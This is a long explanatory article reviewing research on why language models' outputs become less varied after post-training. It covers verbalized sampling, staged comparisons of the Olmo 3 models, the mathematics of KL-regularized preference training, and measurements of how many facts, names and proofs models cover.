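Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that asked the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the responses more varied by most embedding measures. But with the poet prompt, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. This count may have missed some new ideas, because the labeling model failed to classify about twice as many responses as before. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that prompts could make single ideas more novel while different models' ideas stayed similar to one another.

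Keeping the model's earlier answers in its context works better. When Zhang and colleagues kept asking for a different answer in the same conversation, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave answers about as varied as those of the eight people. The models could evidently produce other ideas but rarely did when each request started a new conversation.

Verbalized sampling tries to get this benefit in one request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces the lack of variety to the people whose preferences guide post-training, who tend to favor familiar text. A model trained on their choices gives its most typical joke when asked for one joke. But a typical reply to a request for five jokes contains five different jokes. The method has four steps:

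1. Ask for several responses with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities."
2. The model writes the list, perhaps giving the first joke 0.35, the second 0.25 and the others 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08.
3. An ordinary random number generator picks one joke according to those probabilities.
4. The service shows that joke to the user.

With these probabilities, the effective number of jokes across many users is 4.4. But if the model writes the same list every time, no user will see a sixth joke. The stated probabilities are also text the model generated, not the probabilities it uses to choose tokens. A developer can check them against the correct probabilities for a die roll, but there is no correct probability for a joke.

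Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers to questions that have many valid ones. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each model covered in a list of up to 100.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, list only | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Standard prompt, list with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
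| System prompt, list only | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| System prompt, list with probabilities | 89.3 | 77.6 |

The original form of verbalized sampling (last row) covered fewer answers than the plain request (first row). Most of that loss came with the system prompt, since the plain list did even worse with that prompt. Asking for probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in one. The test measured coverage of known answers, so it doesn't establish how well the method works for stories.

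Drawing at random from the list can also lower quality. If the less probable jokes are worse, some users get a worse joke than the most probable one. A random draw also gives some users a wrong answer to a factual question with one right answer, even when the model's top item is right. If a question has many right answers, such as naming a country in Africa, a random draw is harmless as long as every item on the list is right.

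According to *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), remedies for creative sameness, including changing the temperature and requesting several outputs, often fail to generalize, and some require access to the model's internals while others require input data that may not exist. Asking for a list requires neither, so it is easy to try first.

### What a varied set of stories is worth

Ten different stories are not much use if nine are bad. Zhang and colleagues combined variety and quality by imagining a user who reads responses one at a time. After each response, the user asks for another with probability *p*, called patience. A response that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality score *u*, from 1 to 10. The value of *k* responses is

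(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ

where the sum covers only the responses that are new. The fraction in front keeps the total on the same scale as *u*. The table applies the formula to three imaginary sets of ten stories.

| Set of ten stories | Value at patience 0 | Value at patience 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One excellent story (quality 9), repeated ten times | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Ten different weak stories (quality 3) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
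| Three different excellent stories, then repeats | 9.0 | 4.9 |

A parent who wants one bedtime story has a patience of 0, so only the first story counts and variety adds nothing. The repetitive set is better than the ten weak stories until patience reaches about two thirds. Three excellent stories are still much better than ten weak ones at a patience of 0.8.

The results for individual models show the same pattern. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the test, gave the highest number of distinct responses, 6.7 out of ten, but scored only 2.8 for value at a patience of 0.8. GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct responses and scored 3.3. The best score, 4.6, went to another small model, Gemma 2 2B, which gave 5.7 distinct responses of better quality. Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models did better when only one response counted but lost value faster as patience rose.

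Another approach is to measure variety only among the good responses. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula and colleagues, 2025) found, as Qiu and colleagues note, that a model can lose overall variety without losing variety among its good responses. Suppose two models each write five stories, which form ten pairs. The first model writes five different plots, but only two of the stories are good. The second uses three plots, two of them twice, and all five stories are good. If every story counts, the first model has ten pairs that differ in plot and the second has eight. If only good stories count, the first has one such pair and the second still has eight.

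This result depends on the developer's quality threshold. If the threshold is low enough to admit all five of the first model's stories, that model leads again. Choosing a threshold is difficult because automatic scores are least reliable when responses are close in quality. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from reward models and model judges. Agreement dropped substantially among responses that people rated about equally. An automatic filter may therefore catch a garbled story but also reject a good one because it is unfamiliar, which would remove the variety it was meant to protect.

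Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure how much variety users want, and some creative work also needs consistency. A writer continuing a series about Ziggy the toad needs his name, colors and history to stay the same from one episode to the next, but probably wants several plot ideas. A high temperature is a clumsy way to get them because it makes every token more random, including the ones that state Ziggy's color. The writer would do better to put the established facts in the prompt, ask for five different plots in one reply, and then have the model write out the best one at an ordinary temperature.

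## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Much of the repetition that users see in stories and ideas comes from post-training, although some of what disappears at that stage is bad answers. The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute published a copy of the model after each stage of training. There were up to three stages:

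1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses.
2. Preference optimization gives it pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.
3. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of these copies on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. It sampled 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured the average distance between their embeddings.

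Three groups of models were trained from the base model. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The third group, six RL-Zero models, was trained with reinforcement learning without the first two stages. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Models | After fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
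|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety in fine-tuning, which used about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, and the later stages changed little. The Instruct models began from the fine-tuned Think model, so they started at 38 percent. New examples from a wider range of sources raised that to 62 percent, but preference optimization then removed most of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to take examples from many models. The advice is sensible, but the two sets of examples also differed in format and subject, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

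Reinforcement learning alone preserved variety, but quality suffered. On the GSM8K word problems, the RL-Zero models were as varied as the base model and almost as unreliable. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the problems, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. An RL-Zero model that trained for longer on code was an exception on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. Its success rate was 66.5 percent, up from the base model's 1.6 percent, and its responses remained as varied as the base model's.

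Temperature explains little of the loss of variety. When the researchers moved the base model from its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, to the settings they used for every model, its embedding distance fell by 11 percent, while fine-tuning cut the Think model's embedding distance by 62 percent.

They also made the Think models skip their reasoning, to test whether that format was narrowing the answers. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries, where the final model's embedding distance roughly doubled on all three tests. Those summaries were also much worse. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, a model acting as judge preferred the Think model's summary to a reference summary 98 percent of the time with reasoning and 50 percent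 of the time without it.

The paper also states that developers can't address the loss of variety only by changing how they use a model. Skipping the model's reasoning tests that claim only narrowly. Zhang and colleagues found that several post-trained models, when asked for a different answer in the same conversation, gave answers about as varied as people's, so post-training had made the alternatives rare but hadn't erased them.

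All 13 models have seven billion parameters and come from one family, so the percentages may not carry over to larger or newer models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that the trade-off between following instructions and keeping a variety of meanings worsened with scale, so larger models may have greater losses.

### Errors removed and good answers lost

A model's responses may become more alike because it has stopped making mistakes or because it has stopped giving some of its good answers. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate these effects on tests that a program can mark. They measured the embedding distance among all 16 responses to each problem and among only the correct ones.

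For example, the distance among all responses to geometry problems fell by 0.097, from 0.198 in the base model to 0.101 in the Instruct model. Among correct responses, it fell by 0.058, from 0.145 to 0.087. Dividing 0.058 by 0.097 gives 0.60, so by this method 60 percent of the overall fall is narrowing among correct answers, and the other 40 percent comes from removing errors.

The table compares the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report with the shares that this calculation gives for the two final models.

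| Test | Reported share of genuine narrowing | Share calculated from the average distances |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62–65% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% | 2–10% |

A different way of averaging could explain the gaps. Instruction following has the highest figure and HumanEval the lowest either way, but on MBPP one figure implies that most of the loss was errors and the other that most of it was good solutions. A separate measure, which compares the structure of working programs on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), supports the higher figure. On MBPP, the average difference fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct, while on HumanEval it hardly changed.

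The order of the tests makes sense. An IFEval prompt sets a checkable requirement for the form of a response but leaves the content open, so thousands of quite different responses could pass. On HumanEval, the base model rarely produced a working program, so most of its variety came from incorrect programs. This low success rate also makes the HumanEval share uncertain, because the calculation needs at least two correct responses to a problem. The base model's figure therefore covers only the few problems it could solve, which were probably the easy ones and may have less varied solutions.

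A large share can also be small in absolute terms. For mathematics, Karouzos and colleagues report the Vendi score, an effective number of responses that accounts for partial similarity. Two responses with a cosine similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 responses, and two identical ones count as 1. Among the correct solutions to a GSM8K problem, the base model scored 1.7 and the Think model 1.3, so a student looking for a second method would have found few in either model's solutions.

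### What the loss does to voting

Karouzos and colleagues link the narrowing to smaller gains from self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several samples. On GSM8K, voting among 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points.

The Think model had little room to improve, which is a simpler explanation for most of that difference. It already got 93 percent of problems right with one sample, and at least one of its 16 samples was correct for only about 95 percent, so voting could add almost nothing. A user would also do better with one answer from Think than with a vote among the base model's answers.

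A fairer comparison uses models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics each got about 49 percent right with one sample. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as far apart as the Think model's, and it gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7. This supports the idea that variety helps voting, although the models may also have differed in how often they repeated the same errors.

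Voting had the opposite effect on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, lowering the Think model's accuracy from 8.6 to 6.9 percent. According to Karouzos and colleagues, a loss of variety amplifies the error when a model's most common answer is wrong. But voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0 to 8.6 percent, and the largest drop, 4 points, was for an RL-Zero model that had kept 99 percent of the base model's variety on these questions. Voting therefore reinforced misconceptions whether or not post-training had reduced the model's variety.

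The drawback of narrowing is clearer in how often the right answer appeared at all. At least one of 16 samples was right for 28.5 percent of the questions with the base model, but for under 20 percent with Think and Instruct. Someone who checked every answer against a reliable source would have found the right one more often with the base model.

### Better stories, fewer kinds

Creative writing showed the sharpest conflict between variety and quality. The base model's 16 stories had an effective number of 6.9, while those of Think and Instruct had 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1 mini rated their stories better than the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons.

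Post-training was clearly worthwhile for a reader who wants one story, but the loss of variety is harder to judge for a writer who wants 16 ideas, because nobody separated the good stories from the bad before measuring variety. A base model may continue a writing prompt with something that isn't a story, and 16 failures of different kinds would raise the effective number. The base model's responses scored only 0.23 for variety of words and phrases, compared with 0.80 for the Think model's, even though the base model's embeddings were much further apart. This is some sign of failed responses, since text that falls into loops could produce that pattern.

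The win rate is also imperfect because it rests on one model's judgments, and Karouzos and colleagues treat such judgments of creative work as supplementary. A margin of 97 to 3 is probably too large for a judge's bias to reverse, but the comparison is with a model that nobody would use to write stories. It doesn't show how much quality a developer would lose by keeping, say, twice as much variety.

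Embedding distance can also miss sameness that readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looked at how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Both varied less after post-training, even when developers used methods designed to preserve variety. A method can therefore score well on wording and embeddings while still producing stories that open in similar ways.

### Why preference training concentrates probability

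Preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into a near-certainty in a model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for the two most common methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization.

Suppose a story can open with a storm or a funeral, and 60 percent of raters prefer the storm. The standard way to turn such choices into rewards, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the difference between the two rewards to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If training reaches the best possible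 result, the probability of a response *y* is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is its probability before training and r(y) is its reward. This resembles the softmax formula, with β in the place of temperature and whole responses in the place of tokens. If the two openings were equally likely at the start, the odds of a storm against a funeral become 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| β | Stories that open with a storm |
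|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | almost exactly 100% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, at most one story in 58 would include a funeral, even though four in ten raters would have preferred one.

Setting β to 1 would match the raters' preferences, but it would also keep bad responses. Suppose a garbled opening starts out as likely as the storm opening, and raters prefer the storm in 90 percent of comparisons. With β at 1, the garbled opening would appear one ninth as often as the storm. With β at 0.1, it would appear about once for every 3.5 billion storms. A β small enough to remove garbled text also removes the funeral opening, because the formula doesn't distinguish a response that a minority prefers from one that is slightly worse.

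It is sometimes right to treat disagreement among raters as error. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in the data that Slocum and colleagues used, and earlier work attributes much of this to random error. If 60 percent of raters pick the correct date and the rest are careless, a model that gives the correct date 98 percent of the time is better than one that gives it 60 percent of the time. Preference training then works like a majority vote. But the data record only which response each rater chose, so training treats careless choices and differences in taste the same way.

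Researchers explain the loss of variety in different ways. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes the loss and that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports the second explanation, since a weaker penalty gives less variety. With no penalty, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, the best model would give the top-scoring response every time. Slocum and colleagues still reasonably complain that a single number determines both how close the model stays to its starting point and how widely it spreads its answers, so a developer can't adjust one without the other.

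*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how sensitive the result is to small differences in reward. If two responses start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 with β at 0.001 makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Arbitrary gaps have the same effect. The reward model that Jain and colleagues examined scored 42 higher than 6 by 0.6 points, although the request was for any number. Training on those scores with β at 0.1 would push a model towards picking 42 about 400 times as often as 6.

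Equal rewards don't restore variety either. In mathematics, every correct solution typically scores 1 and every wrong one 0. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that two responses with the same reward keep their original ratio, whatever the value of β. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30 percent of the time and by a diagram 2 percent of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Training that removed every error would leave algebra at 94 percent and the diagram at 6 percent. Algebra would still be 15 times as common as the diagram, and a student would need about 16 attempts on average to see the diagram.

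In that example, the lost variety consists entirely of errors, and the mix of correct solutions is unchanged. The Olmo 3 models did lose variety among their correct solutions, so something else must have contributed. Their reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so any mix of correct solutions earned the same reward, and the objective included no term to preserve the rarer ones. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning cut the distance among the Instruct model's correct solutions from 0.137 to 0.074. But the RL-Zero models also trained without a penalty and lost little variety. The formulas describe where perfect training would end, and real training stops earlier.

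This theory also doesn't account for the largest single loss of variety, which came when the Think model was fine-tuned on examples from two other models. Fine-tuning trains a model to match its examples, so if the examples are alike, a model that learns them well will be repetitive. Both source models had already been post-trained, and Think may have learned their narrow range of outputs along with their skills.

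### Several answers gathered into one

Comparing separate responses can miss variety that post-training has moved inside each one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that this explains much of the apparent loss of variety. According to the paper, post-training removes unhelpful responses and combines the useful content of several short ones into one longer response.

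*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines distributional and Overton pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if its answers, over many requests, match the spread of answers in a population. It has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. If a town is split 70 to 30 in favor of a new bypass, a model with distributional pluralism argues for the bypass in 70 percent of its responses and against it in the rest. A model with Overton pluralism presents both arguments in every response.

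Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 contested questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice, drawing five responses to each. On the contested questions, the chat model's responses were eleven times as long as the base model's and argued both sides much more often, while most of the base model's responses said only yes or only no. Average word overlap between responses rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, which would look like a loss of variety if considered alone.

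The researchers then looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. For each base response to the open-ended requests, GPT-4 rated how helpful it was and how fully a chat response covered it. Base responses with new content were usually unhelpful, and helpful base responses mostly repeated what the chat model had covered.

This is good evidence that counting different responses can exaggerate what a user loses. A person who asks for ways to manage their time gets more from one response with six methods than from five possible responses with one method each, because they would see only one of the five. A fixed list of three story premises has the same advantage over a random draw.

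However, the evidence supports only a narrower claim. GPT-4 rated helpfulness, and because it has itself been through post-training, it may rate an unfamiliar but valuable idea as unhelpful. Five samples can also miss ideas that the base model produces once in a hundred attempts. Covering both sides also isn't always an improvement, since one of the contested questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

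Lake and colleagues also found that some of the sameness was avoidable. When they gave the base model a few example questions and answers instead of further training, its helpfulness on the contested questions rose from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, and the overlap between responses rose only to 0.23. The chat model scored 4.8 for helpfulness, with an overlap of 0.36. The examples therefore produced most of the chat model's gain in helpfulness with about a third of its increase in overlap, although the chat model's overlap figure is inflated because longer texts tend to share more words.

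Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both sides are partly right, to degrees that depend on the task. Their measurements test only half of the argument, because they can separate errors from correct answers but can't tell from the distance between two responses whether post-training made each one contain more. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, the embedding distance between responses from Think and Instruct was only 22 percent of the base model's for each. Users lost a great deal if every response argued for the same side, but much less if each one laid out the main positions.

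Gathering several answers into one response can't help when there is room for only one, such as the plot of a story or the single name a parent wants. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) asked ten open models for even shorter answers. The models had to say which color goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and which of two things is more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Earlier experiments had asked people the same kinds of questions.

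Murthy and colleagues tested whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do, which takes more than random answers. In the color experiment, each person answered twice for every word. If one person says gray both times for "obligation" and another says red both times, they associate the word with different colors, but if both switch between gray and red, their answers vary without showing a difference between them. The researchers simulated separate people by changing the temperature or the prompt, then compared the variation within each simulated person with the variation across the group.

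No model's answers were as varied as the human group's on colors, and only a few models, none of them trained on preferences, reached the human level on similarity. Models with preference training were usually as uniform as those without it, or more so. The Gemma models were an exception on colors when the researchers varied the temperature. Removing errors does not explain these results well, because no color is wrong for "obligation".

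Prompts containing unrelated, randomly shuffled text added the most variety to the model's opinions, more than a higher temperature or a description of the person to imitate did. Researchers who use a model in place of survey respondents often rely on such descriptions.

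## Measurements of how many facts and views released models cover

Post-training also makes answers to factual requests more alike. A good answer to "Tell me about the fall of the Berlin Wall" could focus on the protests in Leipzig, the East German economy or the families the wall had divided. If a model picks the same few facts every time, millions of readers can learn the same small part of the story, even if every answer is true. This is the strongest objection to the rule that factual questions call for little variety. The rule suits questions with one right answer, such as the year the wall fell, but it doesn't justify giving everyone the same facts when there are thousands to choose from.

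Researchers call the range of distinct claims, explanations or valid answers in a model's responses its epistemic diversity. It seems to matter for many requests. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) used GPT-4o to label 500 short questions that people had asked a chatbot, and it labeled 75 percent as having more than one valid answer. That may be an overestimate, because GPT-4o was instructed to apply this label if different people could answer the question differently, which also happens when some of them are wrong.

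### Counting claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, made the largest measurement, which they first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025 on 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as democracy, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War. The method has five steps:

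1. Collect responses. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about each topic, such as "write me an essay about" it, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. It did so once from memory and once with retrieval, which adds passages from web pages to the prompt. This gave 1.7 million responses.
2. Split the responses into claims. Llama 3.1 70B took three sentences at a time and listed the separate statements about the topic, about 70 million in all.
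3. Group claims of equal meaning. Two claims match if each implies the other, according to a smaller language model. A claim and its denial therefore count as different, even though their embeddings are similar.
4. Reduce the samples so that they have equal sample coverage.
5. Compute the effective number of groups, so that a score twice as high means twice as many equally common claims.

Sample coverage is the chance that the next claim a model makes belongs to a group already in the sample. The estimate relies on claims that have appeared only once or twice:

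coverage ≈ 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here *n* is the number of claims, f₁ the number of groups with exactly one claim and f₂ the number with exactly two. Suppose a researcher collects 100 claims from each of two models. The first model's sample has five groups with one claim and five with two, giving a coverage of 0.95. The second has 40 groups with one claim and ten with two, giving a coverage of 0.60. Comparing the full samples would understate the second model's variety, because many of the claims it could make have not yet appeared in its sample. Wright and colleagues therefore removed claims at random from the better-covered samples until their coverage matched that of the least-covered sample.

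The grouping misses some matches. When a judge model checked claims that had been left ungrouped, it classified about 14 percent as belonging in an existing group. Missed matches make the effective number too high, perhaps more so for web pages than for models, because many different writers phrase the same fact in many ways.

### More varied than before, less varied than search

For comparison, Wright and colleagues put the top 40 Google results for each topic through the same process.

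| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Web search | 3,110 |

Search was therefore 18.7 percent more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 percent less varied than search, but the correct figure for that comparison is about 16 percent. The average model without retrieval had less than a third of the variety of search. The true gaps may be larger, because the search results often had lower sample coverage than the models, and Wright and colleagues could remove claims from a sample but not add them.

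However, the comparison describes what a whole population could encounter, not what one person learns, because few people read 40 web pages about a topic. The average response contained about 41 claims, a tiny part of what a model can produce on a topic, and a single page likewise contains a tiny part of what is on the web. The study didn't compare one response with one page.

Epistemic diversity rose over the three years in every family of models except Qwen. GPT-5's was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. Patel and colleagues found that models' creative answers grew more alike over roughly the same years. Both results can be true, because a model can mention more facts about the Berlin Wall and still compare time to a river. Longer responses may explain part of the rise, because a more detailed essay has room for rarer claims. Wright and colleagues capped responses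 at 2,100 tokens but didn't make them equally long.

Retrieval added variety, but more for general topics and those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those from the other countries. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, and retrieval helped most where those searches had returned the most varied pages. A developer who adds retrieval therefore also has to choose varied sources. For five of eight countries, the claims that models made from memory matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language edition, and the reverse was true for none of them. The prompts were all in English, so the study doesn't show what users writing in the local language would get.

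Larger models were less varied. Small models (up to eight billion parameters) scored about 219 claims higher than medium-sized ones, and large models (27 billion or more) scored about 186 lower than medium-sized ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so concentrate on fewer ways to continue a text. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models, so this result doesn't explain why GPT-5 did best.

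### Standard names and standard proofs

Kirsten and colleagues counted valid answers to narrower requests. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to write about or name a well-known chemist, composer, computer scientist, physicist, poet or woman philosopher. They combined these six categories with six formats, such as a short article or a poem, to make 36 prompts.

Over ten separate requests, a model averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles on a well-known physicist. Raising Gemini 3's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference. Its story about a chemist featured Antoine Lavoisier at both 1 and 1.5, and only the way it told his story changed. Similarly, other models kept the hungry hawk in stories about a toad.

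Kirsten and colleagues also compared the names with Wikipedia's lists for each profession. Over thousands of responses, the ten models together named 24 percent of the women philosophers, 23 percent of the chemists, 6 percent of the physicists and 2 percent of the composers. These percentages depend heavily on the length of the lists. The models named 121 composers and only 70 physicists, but the list of composers has 4,983 entries and the list of physicists 1,077. Many of the listed composers would also be poor answers to a request for a well-known one. No model ever mentioned John Williams or Hans Zimmer, two of the best-known film composers, which is stronger evidence of a gap than the low percentage.

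The models could give many more names when asked differently.

| How the user asks for ten answers | Different valid names per prompt | Different valid names across all models and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt in ten new conversations | 2.9 | 227 |
| New conversations, with earlier names ruled out | 7.8 | 275 |
| Follow-up requests for a different person | 8.2 | 511 |

Ruling out earlier names gave each user almost as much variety as follow-up requests did, but it added far less variety across models because it pushed them towards the same next most famous people. A teacher who wants each student to write about a different physicist would therefore do better to have the students ask follow-up questions than to give them all the same list of excluded names.

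The number of different names a model gave by default was also a poor guide to how many it could produce. Gemini 3 gave the fewest by default, but it reached 88 valid names on average when the researchers asked 100 times and ruled out earlier answers. Qwen 2.5, a small model that gave the most by default, reached only 26.

The second test used nine mathematical problems with several known proofs. Each model answered each problem ten times. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but the models Kirsten and colleagues present as examples gave only Euclid's. For Fermat's little theorem, the GPT models mostly used a proof from Euler's theorem, while the Gemini models used induction. Fermat's theorem is a special case of Euler's, so the first proof is short but teaches little to a student who hasn't yet seen why Euler's theorem is true. Students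 may therefore learn different techniques depending on which company's model they use.

### Good and bad narrowing

Losing variety can also improve the answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) defines "generative monoculture" as model output that is narrower than the human writing the model probably learned from. It reports this narrowing in both computer programs and book reviews, with quite different consequences.

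Wu and colleagues compared programs by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet with human solutions to 100 easy competition problems. The models' programs were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human attempt. They also ran faster and used less memory. Among correct programs, the models used a narrower range of algorithms than people did. The narrower range doesn't hurt someone who needs one fast program. The researchers warn that companies with similar code could share the same security flaws, but they didn't test that.

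The comparison of book reviews used ten human reviews of each of 742 books and up to ten reviews from each model. A classifier labeled each review positive or negative. Human reviews were all positive for 2.8 percent of books, compared with 5.9 percent for the Llama 2 base model, 82.1 percent for its chat version, and 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Asking the Llama 2 chat model to write as a particular person lowered its share only to 58.1 percent. At temperature 1.5 without top-p filtering, about half of its reviews were too garbled to use.

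All these models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But they show why the amount of narrowing isn't enough to tell us whether it is harmful. Nothing is lost when a model leaves out slow or broken programs, but a reader deciding whether to buy a book needs to know what its critics disliked. More varied reviews might not help, because a "personalized" review from a model is an invented opinion. A summary of what real readers praised and criticized would be more useful.

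In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked at which ideas disappear. They asked base and post-trained models from eight families to give the best solution to climate change in one sentence, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. Post-training made renewable energy a more common answer and made alternative economic systems and social or political change rarer. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large post-trained models as for small base models. The paper describes this as almost 50 times more frequent, which confuses odds with frequency. If a base model mentions renewable energy in 10 percent of responses, multiplying the odds by 45 raises that to 83 percent, about eight times as often.

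The direction also varied between models. Post-training made the open models mention nuclear power less often, but the commercial models mentioned it much more often. The prompt asked for the single best solution in one sentence, which leaves little room for a second idea, so these results may exaggerate how much is missing from an ordinary, longer answer.

### Whether more claims are worth more

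False claims raise the effective number just as true ones do, so a higher count of claims doesn't mean that readers learn more. The studies differ in how well they control for this.

| Study | What it counted | Check for truth or validity |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Claims | None. They checked only that the claims matched the text |
| Kirsten and colleagues, professions | Names | Wikipedia's lists, or GPT-4o's judgment for names not on them |
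| Kirsten and colleagues, mathematics | Types of proof | None. They told the judge model to ignore correctness |
| Wu and colleagues, programs | Algorithms | They ran every program on test cases |
| Wu and colleagues, reviews | Opinions and themes | None, apart from removing garbled text |
| Peter and colleagues | Proposed solutions | None. They compared the topics with published research |

The missing check matters most for the finding that small models are more varied. Small models tend to make more factual errors, and each new error counts as another claim. This effect can be large. When Kirsten and colleagues pressed Qwen 2.5 for new names, 71 percent of its answers were invalid, and it once offered Aristotle as a woman philosopher. Errors are less likely to account for most of the rise in variety over time, since newer models are generally more accurate, but Wright and colleagues' data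 can't rule that out.

Some of the 3,110 claims in the search baseline are errors or trivia from web pages. If one page gives the right date for a battle and another gives the wrong one, the wrong date counts as an additional claim. A trivial detail, such as the ticket price at a battlefield museum, also counts. A model that left out such mistakes and trivia would score lower, even though leaving them out was reasonable.

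A well-chosen answer may serve a reader better than a random selection of true facts. For example, if a response has room for five of ten true facts about an event, and two of the ten are essential to understanding it, a random selection could leave out one or both.

| How the model chooses five facts | Effective number of facts | Readers who get both essential facts |
|---|---|---|
| The same five every time, including both essential ones | 5 | 100% |
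| Five at random | 10 | 22% |
| Both essential ones and three others at random | 9 | 100% |

Random choice gives the most variety, but it leaves most readers without the facts they need. The third method keeps nearly all the variety and gives every reader the essentials. But someone has to decide which facts are essential, and on a disputed topic that may be what people disagree about.

Kirsten and colleagues consider a standard answer appropriate in many settings and likewise don't recommend maximum variety. They see a problem with one when a user wants to explore or compare, or when a model directs many people to the same few examples. Peter and colleagues add that some views that post-training removes are harmful, so restoring all of them would be a mistake.

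### Knowledge collapse

The larger fear is that people's own knowledge will shrink if they rely on models with a narrow range. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) named this "knowledge collapse". Models tend to produce the most typical views, and because their answers are easy to get, people may stop consulting sources that contain unusual ones. The evidence for this is a simulation in which members of a community choose between traditional methods and a cheaper AI-assisted one. In the default version, a 20 percent discount on AI content left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. That number depends on the simulation's settings, and people can avoid the collapse if they see enough value in seeking out other sources.

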